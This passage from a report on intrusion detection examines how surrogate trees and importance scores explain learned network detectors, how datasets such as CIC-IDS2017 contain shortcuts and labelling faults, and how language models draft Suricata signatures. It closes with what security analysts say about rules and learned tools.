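Fidelity here is the F1 score of the tree's outputs, with the model's outputs treated as the correct answers. The steps after step 1 don't use the true labels, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a poor detector. The tree is meant to reproduce the detector's errors too.

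Jacobs and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that sorted the flows of CIC-IDS2017 into benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. Without pruning, the binary tree had 899 nodes, and so 450 leaves and 450 rules, which they considered largely impossible to understand. Step 4 had already reduced the size of large trees on this task by about a fifth and raised their fidelity by 2 to 3%.

Most of the remaining simplification comes from pruning. Other pruning methods limit the tree's depth or its number of leaves, or balance size against error through a setting that controls size only indirectly. Jacobs and colleagues found that their own method performed much like the better of these. Its advantage is that the user chooses how many rules to read. The loss of fidelity varies. For Kitsune, a neural network detector, cutting the tree to three branches lowered fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94 (measured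 as R², because Kitsune outputs a score rather than a class).

Pruning can remove branches that matter a great deal to an analyst, though. In the three-branch version of the CIC-IDS2017 tree, the path to SSH password guessing requires only that the destination port is 22 and that the server's largest packet is at most about 12,000 bytes. Ordinary packets are far smaller than that, so as a signature this rule would raise an alert on practically every SSH login. Jacobs and colleagues call the use of ports a likely shortcut. The data preparation may also have contributed. Some attacks had only a handful of records, so the group had copied records from the rarer classes until all 14 were equally common. Benign traffic then made up about 7% of the data, and benign SSH logins were a small part of that. A rule that misclassified all of those logins would hardly reduce the tree's fidelity, but it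 would be useless on a network where nearly all SSH traffic is harmless.

### Does the method give the same tree twice?

Each run uses different random samples, so the tree changes. To see how much, Jacobs and colleagues switched off step 7 and ran the method 50 times on the same forest, keeping ten branches each time. They measured agreement, the share of records to which two trees give the same answer. Agreement was high on average, but in a few runs a tree's mean agreement with the others fell to about 80%. A user could have received one of these trees, so Jacobs and colleagues added step 7 to filter them out.

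Choosing the most typical tree protects against an unusual sample, but not against an error that all the candidates share. Two trees can also agree on every record but give the analyst different rules, as when they use different copies of a duplicated feature (see the previous section).

### What perfect fidelity does not prove

The clearest example of this problem is a neural network that another group had trained to tell VPN traffic (encrypted traffic through a private tunnel) from other traffic. Its input was the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee extracted a tree with only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data.

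The three bytes reflect how the samples are laid out, which has nothing to do with VPNs. Each sample starts with some information about the recording, followed by the packet headers. The non-VPN samples all had an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN samples did not, so everything after that point sat in a different position. Byte 49 held the protocol number in most VPN samples (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP) and part of a network card's address in the samples with an Ethernet header. The tree first tested whether this byte was 17 or less.

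Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the network also used these three bytes by overwriting them in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN samples. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. The researchers then altered longer stretches of each sample.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
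| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes made no difference. The missing header had also shifted all the later bytes, so the network could use many other signs of the same fault. A tree-growing algorithm needs only one of these signs to make a good split, and it leaves out the rest. Fidelity can't show whether the network relies on the same sign as the tree, because all the signs occur together in the original data.

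So a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still fail to be faithful, in this report's sense. It correctly predicts the model's output on similar data, but it may describe a different calculation. The tree was still a good lead because it directed attention to the headers, and the later rows of the table confirm that the network depended heavily on the start of each sample. Those rows need careful interpretation because randomising 128 bytes also destroys the beginning of the real content and creates sessions that could never occur. Jacobs and colleagues also used trees as leads when they examined detectors of the Heartbleed and Mirai attacks, and each time they altered or replaced the traffic to test what the tree suggested.

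### Conditions taken from the forest itself

A decision predicate graph uses the forest's own tests instead of training a substitute model. Each distinct test, such as "at most 1.5 acknowledgements", becomes a node, and links connect tests that follow one another along the paths of the trees. A test scores highly if much of the graph can be reached from it by following the links. In *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks* (December 2025), Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues built such a graph from a forest of 20 trees, each at most 16 levels deep. The forest sorted traffic from networked household and industrial devices into four classes (benign, denial of service, reconnaissance and spoofing) with about 91% accuracy.

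The output resembles an importance list with cut-offs. The top condition was `ack_count ≤ 1.5`, and others near the top included a rate above 1,477 and a time to live above 61. The ranking of features behind these conditions closely matched the forest's ordinary feature importance (a rank correlation of 0.89), so the graph mainly adds the cut-offs. The output is not a short rule list, because the three largest groups of related conditions contained 331, 103 and 24 conditions, and a ranking of single conditions does not show which combinations lead to an alert.

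Pereira and colleagues suggest that conditions like the top one could become alert rules, though they did not try it. They report that it holds for 74% of the denial-of-service samples and only 1 to 2% of the benign ones. Because attacks are rare on most networks, most of the rule's alerts would still be false. If 1,000 flows in a million were attacks, the rule would catch 740 of them and also flag about 15,000 benign flows, so fewer than 5% of its alerts would be real. The rule might do worse on other networks because, they explain, benign traffic on the monitored network was mostly TCP, which sends acknowledgements. UDP, the protocol behind many video calls and most lookups of website names, has none, so all UDP traffic would match.

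They also warn that the cut-offs could reflect how the dataset's creators grouped packets into records, if the creators put more packets in each attack record than in each benign one. An analyst who knows the network can raise objections like these because the condition is explicit.

### Which learned conditions fit into a signature?

Suricata cannot run every readable rule, because its rule language was built around packets and their contents, while learned detectors mostly use summaries of finished connections. The following conditions show where the two overlap.

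| Learned condition | Can a Suricata signature test it? |
|---|---|
| The destination port is 22 | Yes, in the header |
| The packet's time to live is 64 | Yes, with `ttl` |
| The source opened 10 connections in 60 seconds | Yes, with `threshold` or `detection_filter` |
| Another signature matched earlier in the same flow | Yes, with `flowbits` |
| The client sent more than 5,000 bytes | Yes, with a byte counter for the flow |
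| The server sent fewer than 3,000 bytes in total | Only with extra conditions |
| The average gap between packets was under 0.1 seconds | No keyword |
| The standard deviation of packet sizes was under 20 bytes | No keyword |
| At least 11 of 20 trees voted "attack" | No keyword |

The sixth row, the second half of the learned rule for SSH password guessing, is easy to mistranslate. Suricata checks a signature while packets are still arriving. At the start of any connection the server has sent fewer than 3,000 bytes, so a direct translation would match every SSH connection within its first few packets. "More than" conditions don't have this problem because they stay true once they are met. A signature writer could test the total only when the packet that closes the connection arrives. The cut-off might still need adjusting, since some tools include packet headers in the byte count and others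 don't.

For the last three rows, a Suricata signature can call a short Lua program. The program could calculate an average gap or even run the trees. But then the analyst has to read a program, so the signature loses much of its advantage over the model.

*RuleAutoPilot* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) illustrates how expert-written signatures use these facilities. One Emerging Threats signature raises an alert if an internal machine opens at least 70 TCP connections to port 135 within 60 seconds. Such counting rules are a minority, and almost all of them also match on content. Of the 13,645 rules Emerging Threats published in two years, 64% inspect unencrypted text. The typical signature therefore tests quite different evidence from the typical learned rule, so translating one into the other takes more than changing the syntax.

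Other methods learn conditions that fit the language from the start. CMIRGen and AutoCombo, for example, use clustering and pattern mining to find strings or attributes that are common in attack traffic and rare in benign traffic, then turn them into signatures. These methods work less well on attacks that closely resemble normal requests, because such attacks may contain no distinctive string.

### Signatures drafted by language models

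A language model can write a signature directly, without the extraction step. The draft is as faithful as any hand-written signature, but it may miss the attack or raise false alarms. Researchers have tested for these errors in very different ways.

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) studies web requests that exploit 281 known vulnerabilities in networked devices. A language model first picks out the part of the request that carries the attack and proposes a condition that separates the attack's value from harmless ones. Software tests this condition on real benign values and on a mock server, and returns any failures to the model for another attempt, up to 13 times. An ordinary program then writes the signature, which avoids syntax errors. The paper compares this method with the two mining methods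 above and with three systems in which a language model writes the rule directly: RuleXploit, GRIDAI and one by Moreno and others.

| Method | Attacks detected | Benign communications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Katsurai | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| RuleXploit | 72.7% | 5.3% |
| GRIDAI | 69.5% | 0.5% |
| CMIRGen | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| AutoCombo | 40.9% | 4.3% |
| Moreno and others | 14.7% | 0.0% |

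The detection figures come from testing the rules on the same attack requests used to write them, so they measure how often a method produced a working rule, not how often that rule would catch a new attack. These rates probably differ because the signature leaves out the general condition that the model generates and instead matches details of the observed attack, such as its path, parameter and value. An attacker who phrases the same command differently might get past it. The false-alarm test produced no alarms on 281 benign communications, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for a busy network. All the language-model systems ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the ranking of the methods might change with a stronger one.

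This comparison leaves out the main contribution of *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a method meant to stop rule collections from filling up with a separate rule for every variant of an attack. The system first decides whether a new sample is a variant of an attack it already covers. If so, it rewrites the existing rule and accepts the new version only if it catches both the new sample and a stored example of the old attack.

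Ur Rehman and colleagues gave their system, RuleAutoPilot, a harder task. It receives a recording of a piece of malware's network traffic, most of it harmless background activity, and has to find the relevant part itself. They used 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families. Each draft rule has to load in Suricata, trigger an alert on the original recording, and trigger none on recordings of harmless programs. A draft that fails goes back to the language model for up to three repair attempts, about half of which succeeded.

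To measure missed attacks, the study compared the drafts' alerts with those of the expert-written Emerging Threats rules on the same recordings. On average, the drafts caught 68% of the flows that the expert rules flagged, and about half of the flows the drafts flagged were also flagged by the expert rules. The combined F1 score was 0.54, up from 0.44 without the three checks. Most of the gain came from replaying the malware. Testing on the harmless recordings barely changed the score but cut false alarms from 0.128% to 0.006% of those recordings. The drafts also worked on other samples from the same malware family, where they caught 57% of the flagged flows and the expert rules caught 60%.

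These scores measure agreement with the expert rules, so a draft that finds an equally good sign of the malware in a different flow counts as wrong. The real precision may therefore be higher. But the false-alarm rate may be too low, because the harmless recordings came from single programs running in a test environment and not from an office full of people. Ur Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that only alerts from a live network could show how well the score reflects daily use.

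Replacing the open-weight model in RuleAutoPilot with the stronger Claude Opus 5 raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.66 on a subset of 200 recordings. The same model in a general-purpose coding tool missed fewer attacks but raised alerts on 11 times as many flows as the expert rules did. In RuleAutoPilot, it raised alerts on 1.5 times as many flows as the expert rules.

Encryption was a bigger obstacle. The F1 score fell from 0.61 on mostly unencrypted recordings to 0.36 on mostly encrypted ones. Many rules for the encrypted recordings relied on the names of the servers that the malware contacted, which newer protocols can also hide. Signatures would then have to depend more on timing and volume, which learned detectors use but Suricata's rule language is least able to express.

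Amazon Web Services has tested draft rules on live traffic. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in production since August 2025, that writes rules for detecting malicious web requests in the company's own format rather than Suricata's. The system first tests each draft on ten requests invented by a language model, seven malicious and three benign. The draft may get two wrong, so a rule that flags two of the three benign requests can pass. In a second check, a model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to match something merely correlated with the vulnerability. Rules that don't inspect the body of a request then run against a sample of up to five billion real requests a month. They pass if they match between 10 and 500 addresses and threat intelligence lists more than 70% of those as malicious. Finally, a security engineer reviews the rule.

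In a comparison on 50 vulnerabilities, adding the second prompt and its feedback produced as many good rules as the invented requests alone, with 67% fewer rules that raised false alarms. This is better evidence about false alarms than any laboratory recording can give. It is much weaker evidence about missed attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks the billions of requests contained. To judge missed attacks, the system relies on the invented requests and the model's own estimate.

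In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) instead asked ten people, with between one year and more than ten years of experience, to judge draft Snort rules. DeepSeek-R1 70B had written the rules from descriptions of vulnerabilities and of the network. It is an older open-weight model, so the results probably understate what current ones can do. The participants judged 37.5% of the rules to be correct and usable. Their main complaint was that the rules were too general and would match ordinary traffic, a fault that replaying harmless recordings is meant to find. They also found mistakes that no syntax check would catch. For example, one rule's message described SSH password guessing, but its conditions matched SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol.

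## Has the detector learned the attack or the test network?

A faithful explanation can show that a detector recognises attacks by some quirk of the laboratory that will not be present in the next network. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that separates attacks from benign traffic in one dataset but has nothing to do with the attack. The missing header in the VPN recordings was one example, and the record number in 5G-NIDD was probably another.

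*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists three ways that shortcuts get into flow data. Addresses can identify the machines used to launch the attacks. Recording times can reveal attacks if each attack ran in its own time slot. If researchers split the flows at random, flows from one recording session can end up in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising the session.

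CIC-IDS2017 is vulnerable to all three. According to the dataset's official page, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017*, the benign traffic imitated 25 users, and the attacks ran from Tuesday to Friday, with none on Monday. Many of the best-documented shortcuts come from this dataset.

### Heartbleed and the connections that stayed open

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public in 2014. In TLS, the protocol that secures most websites, one side can send a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection still works, and the other side sends the content back. The message includes a number giving the length of its content. A vulnerable server does not check that number, so an attacker can send almost nothing, claim to have sent 16,384 bytes, and receive thousands of bytes from the server's memory, possibly including passwords.

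Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the 78 flow features of CIC-IDS2017, and it identified Heartbleed with an F1 score of 1. Their surrogate tree did the same by testing only whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets distinguished the attack almost as well. They then checked the packet recordings and found that the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeats, which they say explains the high values.

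The perfect score was based on only three test records, out of 11 Heartbleed records in the whole dataset. Those 11 may not be separate attacks. CICFlowMeter cut off any flow after 120 seconds, so one long connection would appear as several records. The forest may therefore have been trained and tested on different parts of the same connection.

Jacobs and colleagues then launched 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the original tool and the same packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest did not classify a single one as Heartbleed. (The score covers only that class, so the forest may have flagged some of them as a different attack.)

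This result also counts against the surrogate tree. The new attacks still produced large reply packets, so the tree's single test should have caught them. The forest must also have relied on other values. Closing a connection early changes its duration and packet counts as well as the gaps, so the experiment does not isolate the column responsible. Packet size is a doubtful clue too. Ethernet packets normally carry at most about 1,500 bytes, so a 12,000-byte "packet" is probably several packets that the recording machine merged. A sensor that does not merge packets would never record one that large.

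### The same change against a signature

A person who knows how Heartbleed works can test for the false length directly. The following Suricata signature does so.

```
alert tcp $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"Possible Heartbleed request"; flow:established,to_server; content:"|18 03|"; depth:2; content:"|01|"; offset:5; depth:1; byte_extract:2,3,record_len; byte_test:2,>,record_len,6; reference:cve,2014-0160; classtype:attempted-recon; sid:1000002; rev:1;)
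```

The two `content` options select heartbeat requests. `byte_extract` reads the actual length of the request's record, and `byte_test` requires the payload length specified in the request to be larger. A 3-byte record that specifies a 16,384-byte payload matches. A well-formed request cannot match, because its record contains the whole payload and a few more bytes.

Closing the connection doesn't affect this signature because the signature matches on the request, which arrives before the server replies or either side closes the connection. It would still catch whatever it caught in the original recording when run on the 1,000 new attacks.

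The signature would fail if the attacker finished the TLS set-up before sending the heartbeat, because encryption would hide the claimed length. A signature writer would then have to rely on visible signs, such as a reply much larger than the request, which is close to what the forest used. The signature also required somebody to discover and understand the flaw first.

### Time to live and the position of the machines

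Jacobs and colleagues also examined nPrintML, a detector that turns every header bit in a flow's first five packets into a feature. Each feature is 1 or 0, or −1 if the bit is absent, and there are 4,480 in total. On CIC-IDS2017, nPrintML had an F1 score of 0.999.

The top tests in its surrogate tree used bits of the time-to-live value, which falls by one at each router. The attackers were outside the monitored network and the benign users were inside it. Most attacks came from a Kali Linux machine, which sets the initial value to 64, and the flood from many machines at once (DDoS) came from Windows 8.1, which sets it to 128. Two bits are enough to separate the attacks from the benign traffic, as the binary values show.

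| Sender | Value at the sensor | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, starting at 64 | 64 | 01000000 |
| Inside, starting at 128 | 128 | 10000000 |
| Outside, starting at 64, one router away | 63 | 00111111 |
| Outside, starting at 128, one router away | 127 | 01111111 |

The third bit from the left in a packet's time-to-live (TTL) field is 0 for inside machines and 1 for outside machines up to 32 routers away. Among outside machines, the second bit separates Windows from Linux, which also separates the DDoS attack from the rest. An employee working from home would send packets with the same bits as an attacker's.

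Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live bits and retrained the model, then repeated this with the next prominent features. When only the TCP options remained, the F1 score was still 0.990. These options are connection settings that depend largely on the sender's operating system, so they can also reveal which machine sent the traffic.

They then tested the original model on 12 hours of campus traffic from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The test set had 1,344 denial-of-service flows, 1,366 port scans and 1,337 benign flows. The model recognised none of the denial-of-service flows and 14% of the port scans, and its average F1 score was 0.282. Its recall, the share of each class that it recognised, averaged 0.315 across the three classes, lower than the 0.333 that a model would get by labelling every flow benign.

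The model failed on port scans because it had learned to identify them by the absence of a second packet. Most scans in the training data consisted of one packet, but on campus, most scanners sent a second packet to reset the connection.

In this test, a flow was labelled an attack if a Suricata signature fired and benign if none did. The test therefore measured how well the learned detector agreed with signatures, and any attack that the detector found but Suricata missed would have counted as a false alarm. This biases the comparison towards signatures, but it can hardly explain why the detector missed 86% of the port scans, which are among the easiest attacks to recognise.

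### Mirai and the volume of traffic

Mirai is malicious software that takes over devices such as cameras and uses them to flood other machines with traffic. The detector Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and gives unusual traffic higher scores. Jacobs and colleagues found that Kitsune's scores on a Mirai recording depended mainly on the packet rate. The infected devices in that recording sent requests at about six times the normal rate. When the researchers spaced the requests out without changing their order, the scores fell into the range for benign traffic.

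This fault is milder than the one with time to live, because volume is a real property of a flood and a slower attack does less damage. But an infected device also searches for other victims and contacts its controller, and it can do both with little traffic. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple statistical threshold on volume performed about as well as Kitsune on the same recording.

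### How to check a suspicious feature

Someone who knows how the dataset was created can start with the top features in an importance list or surrogate tree and consider whether they would mean the same thing on another network. Plotting each feature's values by class helps. In the Heartbleed plots, the attack's values lay far from all others. Such a wide gap is unlikely on a busy network, where large downloads and long connections are common.

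*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, suggests training a model on one feature at a time, a simpler test that needs no explanation method. A column that identifies attacks by itself is suspect. The survey reports that even single-rule models do well on most security datasets. Jacobs and colleagues add that a short rule can also mean the task is easy and needs no machine learning.

Removing the suspicious features and retraining is harder to interpret. In *Explainable AI for Comparative Analysis of Intrusion Detection Models* (2024), Corea, Liu and colleagues trained seven types of model on UNSW-NB15 and masked one feature at a time. Most of the models depended heavily on fewer than three features, often time-to-live values. Corea and colleagues warn that such models may be useless on another network. The random forest lost little accuracy even with its top two features masked, which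 they count as robustness.

Jacobs and colleagues read the same kind of result as a strong sign that the data contains further spurious patterns. Either reading can be right, because a model that loses one feature may be able to use other real signs of the attack or other artefacts of the recording. The score after removal is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check which features the retrained model uses.

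The most informative check is to test the detector on new, realistic traffic in which the attack still works but the suspected shortcut is gone, as with the 1,000 closed connections. Altering recorded traffic is easier but can create flows that no network would carry. For instance, slowing down the Mirai requests also made Kitsune give high scores to some benign packets, and Jacobs and colleagues could not establish why.

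As Jacobs and colleagues point out, one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model is not trustworthy, but if these checks find none, the model may still be untrustworthy.

### Faults in the dataset itself

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the packets and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic in CIC-IDS2017, which Sharafaldin and colleagues had described as completely labelled.

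The largest fault was that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first FIN packet, although each side of a connection sends one. The remaining packets, usually two, became a new flow with the same label. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. After the correction, the number of SSH password-guessing records fell from 5,898 to 2,988, so about half had been leftovers.

Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest used four features, including the client's first window size, to distinguish the leftovers of different attacks. Sharafaldin and colleagues ranked that window size as the most important feature for detecting SSH password guessing, so their ranking may partly reflect a mistake in CICFlowMeter.

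The labels were another problem because the dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it matched an attack's addresses and time period, without checking its content. Many flows labelled as attacks were connections that failed or carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet class, the controller had rejected two out of three connections from infected machines, and the forest had learned to recognise the rejections.

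Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and relabelled the empty attack connections as benign. The next table shows the effect on a random forest.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
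| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,980 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average was 0.99 both before and after the correction, because the rare classes hardly count towards it. A reader who saw only the average would not have noticed the faults or their correction. The corrected test data had three SQL injection records, and the forest missed all of them.

A detector can also score highly on an attack that would not have worked. The tool used for the "DoS Hulk" class is meant to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but this version sent requests to close them. The forest still had an F1 score of 0.99 on that class, which has more than 158,000 flows.

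*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (Lanvin and colleagues, 2022) later reported more errors: duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and unlabelled attacks. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) documented further faults in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and published a rebuilt dataset with its labelling procedure.

*Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compared five versions of CIC-IDS2017. The version by Engelen and colleagues had 222 attack flows on the Thursday. The version by Lanvin and colleagues had 64,407, nearly all of them port scans that earlier versions had labelled benign. On those earlier versions, a detector that correctly flagged the scans would have been marked down for false positives. The repaired CICFlowMeter also had a new fault that left some flows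 with more than 100 packets that close or reset a connection.

Random forests scored highly on almost every version, and Pekar and Jozsa did not see the large improvements reported after earlier corrections. Their result is compatible with that of Engelen and colleagues, whose reported gains were in small classes. Pekar and Jozsa warn that a good score can hide bad data. A forest can learn to separate the labels it is given even if those labels or the measurements are wrong.

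### Scores on another dataset

A detector that has learned about attacks in general should work on a dataset from a different laboratory. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on four datasets with the same 43 NetFlow features. These are their F1 scores for a random forest, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on BoT-IoT | Tested on CIC-2018 | Tested on ToN-IoT | Tested on UNSW-NB15 |
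|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.8 | 22.3 | 85.5 | 4.9 |
| CIC-2018 | 12.9 | 95.4 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| ToN-IoT | 46.8 | 4.5 | 77.3 | 0.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 92.2 |

The one high score between different datasets, 85.5%, is less impressive than it looks, because 64% of flows in ToN-IoT are attacks and a detector that flagged everything would score 78%. More than 99% of flows in BoT-IoT are attacks, so a model trained on it is rarely penalized for flagging benign traffic. After training on BoT-IoT, three of the four types of model scored the same as one another on each new dataset, which suggests that they were all flagging nearly everything.

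Results also depended on which dataset was used for training. A related type of tree ensemble scored 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 4.9% when the datasets were swapped. Layeghy and Portmann used SHAP values to look for the cause. In the failing cases, one or more features had corresponded closely to the labels in the training dataset but not in the test dataset.

Removing features that might identify the test network, such as time to live and packet lengths, helps only sometimes. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on a CIC dataset, removing more of these features each time. The F1 score on the CIC dataset was 0.049 with the smallest set removed. With more removed, it fell to 0.028, and the model missed 98.5% of attacks. The score rose to 0.812 only after a drastic cut to 29 features. When the model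 was trained on the CIC dataset and tested on UNSW-NB15, detection collapsed even with those 29 features.

All three models scored between 0.9966 and 0.9972 on UNSW-NB15, so a developer who had only that dataset could not have known which would work elsewhere. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise found that random splits can greatly inflate results and that models transfer poorly even between closely related datasets.

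A detector may perform worse on a new dataset because the network is different or because the attacks are. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) separates these causes by staying within a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and leaving one family of attacks out of the training data at a time. The network stays the same, so any failure comes from the new attack. Bouke and colleagues had earlier found that detection of unfamiliar attack families could fall to zero. A detector can therefore recognise only the attacks it trained on, even if it doesn't rely on peculiarities of the test network.

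### Importance rankings on another dataset

A detector can have stable importance scores even if it has learned the test network rather than the attack. Bouke and colleagues trained a model on five different portions of CIC-IDS2017 and found an average correlation of 0.91 between the SHAP rankings. But all five portions came from the same machines in the same week, so a shortcut that works only on that network would be just as stable as a real sign of an attack.

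*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports that the feature with the highest SHAP values in a decision tree was common in one industrial dataset but rare in two others. The feature recorded that a flow had no destination port, which was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in the first dataset but only 0.42% and 0.09% in the others. Five port features accounted for 83% of the tree's total importance, even though the researchers had replaced exact port numbers with four broad groups to prevent shortcuts.

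*Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared SHAP rankings for a model on its own dataset and on others. The connection state, which records how a connection opened and closed, ranked first in both cases, but its importance almost doubled on unfamiliar data. The study takes this as a sign that the feature is valuable for robust detection. The increase doesn't show that, because SHAP values measure how much each feature moved the output, whether or not the output was right. If a model makes more mistakes on new data, the feature that gained importance may be causing them.

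### Are the datasets to blame?

One reply is that bad data caused these failures, and that the same algorithms would learn real signs of attacks from good data. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, give this some support. They examined nine published models for network tasks, all with F1 scores close to 1, and judged none of them credible. In every case they traced the problem to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. They chose the models informally, and Jacobs and colleagues had already studied seven of the nine, so the study does not show how common the problem is.

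Better data improved one of the detectors that Engelen and colleagues trained. The Slowhttptest attack ties up a web server by sending a request in small, delayed pieces. After the corrections, the forest's score for this attack barely changed, but the gaps between packets, which a human analyst would also look for, became an important feature.

There is less evidence from real networks. The campus test provides little evidence for or against this reply, because that model had trained on laboratory data. The neural network at Tallinn University of Technology learned from real alerts, but it only sorted alerts that signatures had raised, and its test alerts came from the same organisation and period as its training alerts.

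Real traffic also lacks reliable labels. MAWIFlow, for example, contains real traffic from 2011 to 2021 and reflects how networks change, but it has no complete record of which flows were attacks, according to the review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). *ConCap* (2025), which presents a tool for generating traffic, stresses that networks differ so much that a detector may work on one real network and fail on another. Good data would then produce a detector for the network it came from, and each new network would need its own labels.

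A forest trained on thousands of varied Heartbleed attacks would probably stop relying on open connections. But none of the 78 flow features contains the length that the attacker claims, so the forest could never learn the condition that the signature tests. It could learn only the attack's effects on sizes and times, which some harmless connections share.

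## What do working analysts say about rules, learned detectors and explanations?

Importance scores can expose a shortcut only if somebody reads them and begins to doubt the detector. In a security operations centre, that person would often be an analyst. Several research groups have asked analysts what they think of learned detectors and their explanations. The answers are good evidence of what people want and will tolerate, but weaker evidence of whether an explanation improves judgement, because people can like an explanation and still use it badly.

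For *Too Much to Trust?*, the largest of these studies, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who handle alerts and interviewed 24. Nine of the interviewees worked in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3. The six main findings are based on the interviews and include no percentages from the survey.

The interviewees mostly wanted to know what had happened and what to do next. A Tier 2 analyst would look at the recommended actions first and at feature scores later, if at all. Another wanted to know which logs or past incidents a figure such as "92% confidence" was based on. Several pointed out that an alert often marks one step in a longer attack, while most explanations cover a single alert.

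The paper illustrates the difference with a log entry for a failed SSH login by the invalid user "admin". An importance method would highlight the words "failed password", the username and the source address. Rastogi and colleagues prefer an explanation that adds that the same address has tried several machines and that threat intelligence links the activity to a known password-guessing campaign. An analyst can do more with those two facts, although neither appears in the log entry and the detector may not have used them.

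### Accepting a less accurate detector

According to Rastogi and colleagues, participants were consistently willing to accept explained outputs, even from a less accurate model, if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The only support for the part about accuracy is one analyst's remark that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. The researchers did not vary a model's accuracy in the interviews to see when people stopped accepting its output.

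If the claim is right, analysts could accept a false alert because its explanation is plausible, since they judge relevance and evidence by reading that explanation. Suppose a backup script with an outdated password triggers a detector, and the explanation mentions repeated login failures and a current password-guessing campaign. Both statements could be true even though the alert is wrong, and a more convincing explanation gives the analyst less reason to check the server.

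Analysts would learn to correct only some of these mistakes from experience. Tier 2 will probably tell them when they escalate a false alarm, but if a convincing explanation leads them to dismiss a real intrusion, they may never find out.

Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve on which trust rises with the complexity of an explanation, peaks and then falls. They built it by rating interview statements for complexity and trust. The 20 ratings in the paper do not show the fall. Average trust is 4.8 out of 10 for low-complexity explanations, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. They left out some ratings for lack of space, so the fall may be in those. Also, three of the six high-complexity ratings are for statements that praise recommended actions, which is not the same as wanting more detail.

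The paper also reports a pilot test in which average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes when explanations were adapted to the analyst's role. It does not give the number of analysts or the share of alerts they judged correctly, so they may have become faster without becoming more accurate.

### Learned tools beside rules

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 security practitioners who were asked to compare learned tools directly with rules. The interviews took place between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two of the participants were security analysts. The others were seven managers, three engineers, three researchers, two developers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

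Thirteen of the 18 people considered learned tools hard to use, and four considered them usable. Seven described rules as usable, and two mentioned problems with them. These are counts of what came up in open conversation rather than votes, so the nine people who didn't comment on the usability of rules may have had no complaint.

The main complaint about learned tools was that their alerts did not help analysts find the cause. One manager compared the alerts to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what. An engineer said that a rule's alert is easier to trace back to the condition that caused it.

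Analysts cannot always make sense of an alert by reading the rule's condition. The same manager described analysts who, when they could not understand an alert, went to find the person who had written the signature. This tended to happen when a rule was complicated or came from somebody else, and both are common. An analyst whose rules come from a public collection may have nobody to ask. A researcher who worked with both kinds of tool checked them in much the same way, by running them on historical data and looking for false alarms.

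Ten participants already used rules and learned tools together. One researcher estimated that rules could provide more than 90% of detection, with learned models covering patterns people cannot see. Six said that learned tools should not work alone, and some were particularly wary of letting them respond to an attack automatically. Participants also valued rules because they are quick to fix. An engineer can add a condition to stop a false alarm, whereas a learned model needs many examples of the new case and retraining.

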